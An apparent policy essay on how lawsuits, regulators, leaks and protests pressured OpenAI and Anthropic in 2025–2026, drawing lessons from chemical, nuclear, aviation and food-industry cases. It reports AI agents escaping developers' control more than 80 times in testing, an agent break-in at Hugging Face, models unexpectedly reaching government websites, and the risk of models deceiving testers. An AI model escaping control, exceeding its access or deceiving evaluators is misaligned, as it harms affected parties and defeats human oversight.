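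International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each known incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business $200,000 each. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices would probably matter more than the money. No court has ruled on these claims.

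In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, and many of the 80 could have been trivial. Still, Bonta learned of far more incidents than the public had, probably because he had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's consent and had been able to study only one incident.

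A state that sues the AI industry also risks losing money the industry brings in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report found that AI had drawn $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, but a successor may be more reluctant to seek an order that would drive testing out of the state.

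At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states also want courts to halt all testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. The protesters outside OpenAI's offices want something similar, but a court could enforce what the states are asking for.

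Florida sued Altman as well as OpenAI. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including negligence and deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General wants Altman held personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". A personal claim might change a chief executive's behaviour when a fine on a rich company would not. But it also gives the executive's lawyers a strong reason to advise against speaking candidly about risk.

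### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person familiar with the inquiry, who said the agency would examine whether the companies had broken laws against unfair and deceptive practices. It would probably consider harm from rogue AI systems, and it planned to demand documents and seek testimony from top executives. The inquiry began before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't have prompted it, though it may have sped it up.

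The FTC has not announced any violation or penalty. It is also hard to credit the inquiry with making the companies more open. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that a week before the inquiry was announced, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites. Keith adds that OpenAI delayed a new model over safety concerns in the week of the announcement. OpenAI may have known about the inquiry by then, but it was also facing criticism from its staff, the press and Congress.

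The inquiry could make some partnerships harder. The FTC also plans to request information from METR, according to a CBS News report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Companies give METR sensitive records on the understanding that it will publish only its conclusions. If a regulator can obtain those records from METR, a company's lawyers may want to share fewer of them. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting what companies tell evaluators while still letting regulators demand the same facts from the companies themselves.

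President Trump has treated investigations of this kind as a reason not to regulate. He wrote in September that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". But the FTC and the Justice Department mostly act after someone has been harmed, and the companies' critics worry most about irreversible harm.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

The quickest documented result of public criticism came in October 2026. On October 16, Politico published the federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade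 a federal judge to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode agreed, objecting that a judge would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer but not the harm the public might suffer without one. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote SB 53, criticized the draft by Anthropic's own standard. The company had said in June that a federal law should replace state laws only if it was at least as strong as Anthropic's safety proposals.

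Charlie Bullock of LawAI defended the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had proposed, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock liked that it would give auditors continuing work and better access to information. He also saw a case for weaker emergency powers, since a president who disliked a company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because Washington had made it suspend its most advanced models in June. But Bullock thought the bill was weaker than FRONTIER in important ways and that new bills should go further.

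Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite the section on state laws, whose wording it called "not precise enough". States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for deaths and damage, which came from California's law. He still wanted a court to decide before the government could block a model. Mowshowitz thought this missed the main objection, that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards.

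Anthropic's position continued to change. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei, in his essay of November 30, proposed outside audits that could block unsafe systems and a federal law that would set only a minimum for the states. The leak probably caused Cimino's promise, since he made it within two days, in direct reply to the critics. The cause of Amodei's later proposals is less clear, because by then the Democrats had won Congress and a bill that overrode strong state laws had much less chance of passing.

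Criticism worked quickly here because Anthropic had already said publicly what a good federal law would need, so critics could quote its own words. Anthropic also lost very little by promising to change a draft that Congress had not adopted. And critics could read the text only because someone had leaked it. Most lobbying happens in private, where outsiders cannot object. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

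### Protest outside the offices

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 and then founded a campaign called Stop the AI Race. In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched with the campaign past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Their only demand was that the chief executive of every major AI company promise to pause if all the other companies credibly did the same.

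A second march, on July 11, drew about 400 people according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), or over 200 according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. The companies did not respond directly. Wilkins' *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026) reports that in August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed. In October, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest to "freeze" AI, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026).

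None of these actions has a documented effect on a company's decisions, though some of what the marchers wanted has come closer. In January, when a journalist asked Demis Hassabis about a collective pause, he answered "I think so", but this was before the first march. In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals. This offer fell short of a pause, and the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation probably influenced him more than the marches did.

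Protest may have more effect on voters and politicians than on executives. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher at the July march, doubted that demonstrations alone would change much but thought they could prompt people to contact their representatives. Protesters marched again on September 17, finishing at City Hall. They asked the mayor to declare an AI emergency and called for a global treaty, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). After his month outside OpenAI, Elliot Callender was planning protests at the US Capitol.

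AI became a major issue in the November elections, and incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. The few hundred marchers deserve little credit for that, since voters were also worried about jobs, electricity bills and the break-in. But the marches took few resources, and no company is known to have become less open because of them.

### Retaliation and other costs

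OpenAI's subpoenas of 2025 are the clearest case of a company making opposition burdensome. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and OpenAI demanded documents from nonprofits that had criticised the plan, to find out whether Musk was backing them. These included Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, a 76-year-old charity. Calvin said that OpenAI had also asked for Encode's private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting at the time.

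Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics", according to Transformer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended them, but Joshua Achiam, another senior employee, said publicly that the subpoena to Encode "doesn't seem great". A small charity has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide, and others may keep quiet to avoid receiving one. The subpoena did not silence Encode. The following July, Encode helped to organise the employees' petition on pacing, which OpenAI endorsed.

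Political spending is a larger threat, because it can frighten legislators as well as campaigners. In November 2025 Leading the Future, the fund backed by a16z and Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. The governor had not yet signed the act, so politicians still negotiating over it could see that they might be targeted too if they supported it.

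The industry has since become less confident. Mowshowitz notes that Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then took back $25 million. This supports Shakeel Hashim's view in 2025 that safety advocates overestimated the industry's money, though Meta still left $40 million in the campaign.

Evaluators have good reason to fear losing access, but there is no documented case of a frontier developer cutting one off for publishing criticism. METR, for example, kept its place inside Anthropic after its critical October review. This is only weakly reassuring, because evaluators who fear losing access may soften their criticism before anyone else sees it.

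The most serious harm from public pressure is violence, such as the firebomb attack on Altman's home, which PauseAI condemned. An attack like this hurts its victims above all, but it also gives companies a reason to keep staff away from protesters and lets their lobbyists describe peaceful critics as dangerous.

### Hostile words and threatened profits

The cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the view that companies retaliate because critics threaten their plans, rather than because critics insult them. If so, politeness would protect critics from retaliation much less than it would if insults were the cause.

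Encode received a subpoena after it had opposed OpenAI's restructuring and supported a bill, both ordinary work for an advocacy group. Trazzi led a crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei, and neither of their companies is known to have acted against the campaign. Leading the Future targeted a legislator who had passed a bill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, heard from several people at think tanks that Nvidia complained to their bosses when it disliked what their work implied. Their research threatened chip sales, and nothing in Adler's account suggests they had been rude.

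Harsh language has not ended cooperation either. Bonta accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, and OpenAI replied that it would continue to work "constructively" with his office. A company can't ignore an attorney general, so this shows only that insults matter little when the speaker has power. The reaction to Anthropic's bill is better evidence, because none of the bill's critics could compel the company to do anything. Bullock praised the draft before listing its faults, while the policy researcher Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Cimino answered the main objections in a single post, without treating the angrier critics as enemies.

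Wording may matter more in dealing with the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a speech about his unease at building systems that nobody fully understands. David Sacks then accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. He seems to have been reacting to the policy rather than the wording, since the speech attacked no one. But when Sacks later denied that the White House was targeting Anthropic, he listed many ways the company had offended the administration, which suggests that he had also been keeping track of slights.

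The attack on Altman's home is the only serious harm that a threat to profits can't explain. Hostile talk about executives may have contributed to it, but so may the belief that AI is about to kill everyone, which many people express without insulting anybody. Campaigners could stop insulting executives without losing anything they have won. Because they can't stop warning of extinction without giving up their cause, they also have to say plainly and often, as PauseAI does, that the danger does not justify violence.

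## What other industries show about partnership and pressure

Outsiders have been pressing AI companies for only a few years, too short a time to learn which concessions last. Environmental and animal welfare groups have dealt with reluctant companies for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund

In the late 1980s McDonald's sold its burgers in foam boxes. The Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes, a grassroots group, ran a campaign called McToxics against them, and schoolchildren became some of its loudest supporters, according to EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins*. McDonald's defended the boxes as clean and recyclable. Rather than campaign, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a national group with its own scientists, offered to study the company's waste.

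EDF and McDonald's formed a joint task force in 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that both sides were wary. EDF took no payment, and McDonald's accepted limits on using the group's name. That November the company announced it would phase out the foam boxes. The Los Angeles Times' *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly* pointed out that other groups had argued with McDonald's about waste for years with less success.

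Through its access, EDF also found that nearly 80 percent of the waste came from behind the counter, in kitchens and supply chains, where the protesters could not see it (Environmental Defense Fund, *McDonald’s saves billions cutting waste*). In the partnership's first decade, McDonald's eliminated more than 300 million pounds of packaging and cut its waste by 30 percent (QSRweb, *McDonald's marks sustainable partnership milestone*, 2010). Nobody compared McDonald's with a similar chain that had no such partner, so it is hard to say how much of this McDonald's would have done anyway.

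EDF's own account of its partnership with McDonald's begins with public pressure, though the case is often told as a victory for quiet partnership. McDonald's had more reason to want a respectable partner while others were attacking it. AI evaluators may benefit from protest in the same way.

McDonald's saved money by using less packaging and did not fall behind its rivals, but those savings are harder to reproduce at AI companies. OpenAI made a similar concession when it quickly fixed the security flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent. A long pause in training would be very different, because it could put a company behind its rivals.

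### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls in the United States found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

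The codes listed what a company should work on but didn't set how much it should achieve. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In its first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with similar-sized plants in the same line of business.

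Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their sector, and afterwards they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They therefore hesitated to say that the programme had made its members worse, but they found no evidence that it had helped. Over the same years the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise falling pollution under the programme even if the programme had contributed nothing. AI companies can likewise advertise improvements made under their voluntary commitments, even if the commitments didn't cause them.

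Later studies of the programme found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9 percent more than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that joining cut a plant's chance of an accident by 69 percent, or about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

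One plausible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while routine emissions rarely do. If so, voluntary cooperation among AI companies might help prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face but do less about problems that stay inside a company, such as a model that has learned to deceive its testers.

King and Lenox suggested that informed outsiders with the power to punish might fix the programme. In 2005 the industry made outside certification compulsory, which brought in outsiders but little punishment. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found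 no significant average effect on accidents either.

This is discouraging for the White House accord, which also relies on outside auditors and has no penalties. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own plan even if the plan requires very little.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies had much more success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over one hundred interviews to explain how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the utilities' fear that one company's accident would ruin them all.

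In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how INPO worked. About 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, visited each site every two years. The review took five or six weeks, including two at the site. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

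INPO could embarrass people, and it also had help from organisations with financial and legal power. The utilities' shared insurer looked at INPO's grades and charged safer plants less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant. In the mid-1980s INPO's inspectors found workers asleep on the job at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan to reopen the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

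The evidence that INPO made plants safer is suggestive but less rigorous than the research on Responsible Care. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation both fell a great deal, but the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. And in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

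INPO does offer an answer to Dave Karpf's objection that nobody could pay embedded evaluators enough without compromising them. Each utility paid INPO according to how many reactors it owned, and INPO matched the industry's salaries. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, still questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry could be impartial. But a levy on every company is safer than a contract with one, because no single company can cut off the money.

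AI companies partly share the utilities' fear. Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. That risk gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but also a temptation to let the others pay for it. The utilities had an advantage because most were regulated monopolies in their own regions, so they could teach a neighbour to run a safer plant without losing customers to it.

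New nuclear companies behave more like AI companies. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's supplier scheme in April 2026. An industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers question anything that does not directly contribute to profit. Oklo, a reactor start-up that Sam Altman has backed, said it hoped to join.

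Insurers could not easily put the same pressure on AI companies. Trout finds that existing policies exclude many catastrophes and limit what they pay for the rest. Nobody can insure against human extinction. Trout favours making companies buy cover for non-existential disasters, but estimates that commercial insurers could offer one company at most about $20 billion.

### Leniency for pilots who report mistakes

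In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead, which led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

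Suppose a pilot drifts from the altitude assigned by air traffic control and sends NASA an account within ten days. NASA's analysts may phone with questions before they remove the pilot's name and send back a dated slip as proof of the report. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence. If it learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence once it sees the slip.

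The leniency does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports on these terms and has used them to warn airlines and airports of hazards. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common a mistake is. No one has been able to run an experiment to find out how many crashes the system has prevented.

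AI companies and their employees could report near-misses to a neutral body in the same way. California's lawsuit against OpenAI quoted the company's own disclosures, something the FAA promises pilots it will not do. Under a rule like the FAA's, the state could still have sued over the Hugging Face break-in, because the harm had already happened and Hugging Face had found it independently.

But pilots report partly because the FAA could otherwise punish them. A promise of leniency is worth much less to an AI company that faces few penalties. Pilots also gain nothing from flying at the wrong altitude, whereas a company may profit from skipping a safety test. Leniency would therefore have to exclude deliberate risks, as the FAA's does, and investigators might struggle to tell these from mistakes.

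### Threats that end

The economists David Baron and Daniel Diermeier modeled activist campaigns in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007). In the model, an activist group makes a demand of a company, threatening harm if the company refuses and promising a reward if it agrees. The reward may simply be that the campaign stops.

A company has more reason to give in to a boycott if campaigners will stop once it does. Suppose a change would cost a company $3 million and a boycott would cost it $5 million. If the boycott ends when the company gives in, giving in saves $2 million. But if campaigners would go on to do $3 million of damage anyway, giving in costs $6 million in total and refusing costs $5 million, so the company will refuse.

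Campaigns for cage-free eggs follow this model closely. Groups such as The Humane League ask a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the company refuses, they run advertisements and hold protests against it. If it signs a pledge, they stop and often thank it publicly.

Companies have fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges that have come due, according to recent reports from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups. McDonald's pledged in 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States within ten years and finished about two years early. The cage-free share of US laying hens rose from less than a tenth in the mid-2010s to about 40 percent in 2024.

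The figure of nine in ten comes from the campaigners, and it makes their results look a little better than they are because many of the hardest American pledges were not due until 2025. Some large supermarkets have fallen behind, and Kroger replaced its promise with a weaker goal for 2030. States including California also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so campaigns deserve only part of the credit for the change in American farming. Even so, the companies that made these pledges have a much better record of keeping them than the leading AI companies have with their pledges to pause.

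The egg campaigners had an easier task. Cage-free eggs cost a little more, but a company that switches to them does not risk losing its whole market. The campaigners also asked for something precise and could end their protests when they got it. PauseAI wants a ban, so it can't offer OpenAI that bargain. Stop the AI Race could come closer because it asks only for a conditional promise to pause. It could publicly stop protesting against the first company to sign, although it could not promise that PauseAI would do the same.

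### Radical and moderate groups

The radical flank effect is the influence of extreme groups on support for moderate ones in the same movement. It could raise or lower that support. Protesters who block roads might make a polite lobby group look reasonable, or they might make the whole cause look unreasonable.

The sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the aims or methods of a second group varied. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical aims alone did not increase support. The radical tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme by comparison, so people identified with it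 more.

In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The protest was national news, so the researchers had no comparison group that was sure not to have heard about it, and something else that week might have caused the rise.

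Neither study measured whether a company or government gave the moderates anything. The experiments recorded what people said just after reading a short description, and the British survey covered only a few weeks. A moderate group may also gain while its cause suffers. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests reduced people's support for the movements behind them.

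The results apply best to AI groups that need public support, such as ControlAI when it asks voters to write to their representatives. They apply less well to METR, which mostly needs the companies' consent, because executives know far more about the groups around them than survey respondents do. EDF's experience with McDonald's is closer to METR's position, though it is only one case. Violence would be wrong even if it made moderate groups more popular.

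### Which conditions hold for AI

The table sets out what each approach seems to have depended on and whether AI companies are in a similar position.

| Approach | What helped it work | Whether this holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Other groups were attacking the company, and the changes were cheap | Partly: there is plenty of outside pressure, but slowing down is expensive |
| Self-regulation | Members shared one reputation, competed little, and faced a regulator that could close them | Mostly not: they share some of the blame for accidents, but compete fiercely and need no licence |
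| Protected reporting | A neutral body took the reports, and a regulator had penalties to waive | Not yet: some states require incident reports, but penalties are small |
| Targeted campaigns | The demand was precise and affordable, and the campaign stopped when the company agreed | Sometimes: outsiders can check a published policy, but not the pace of training |
| Radical and moderate groups together | The public could see how the groups differed | Probably, for groups that need votes; unknown for those that need access |

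Governments could supply several of the missing conditions. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk. Lawfare compares it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes binding rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. The forum has no legal powers, and membership is voluntary. Congress could change both and let a regulator act on what the forum's inspectors found, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

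A law couldn't make AI companies compete as little as nuclear utilities did in 1979, but it could hold them all to the same rules.
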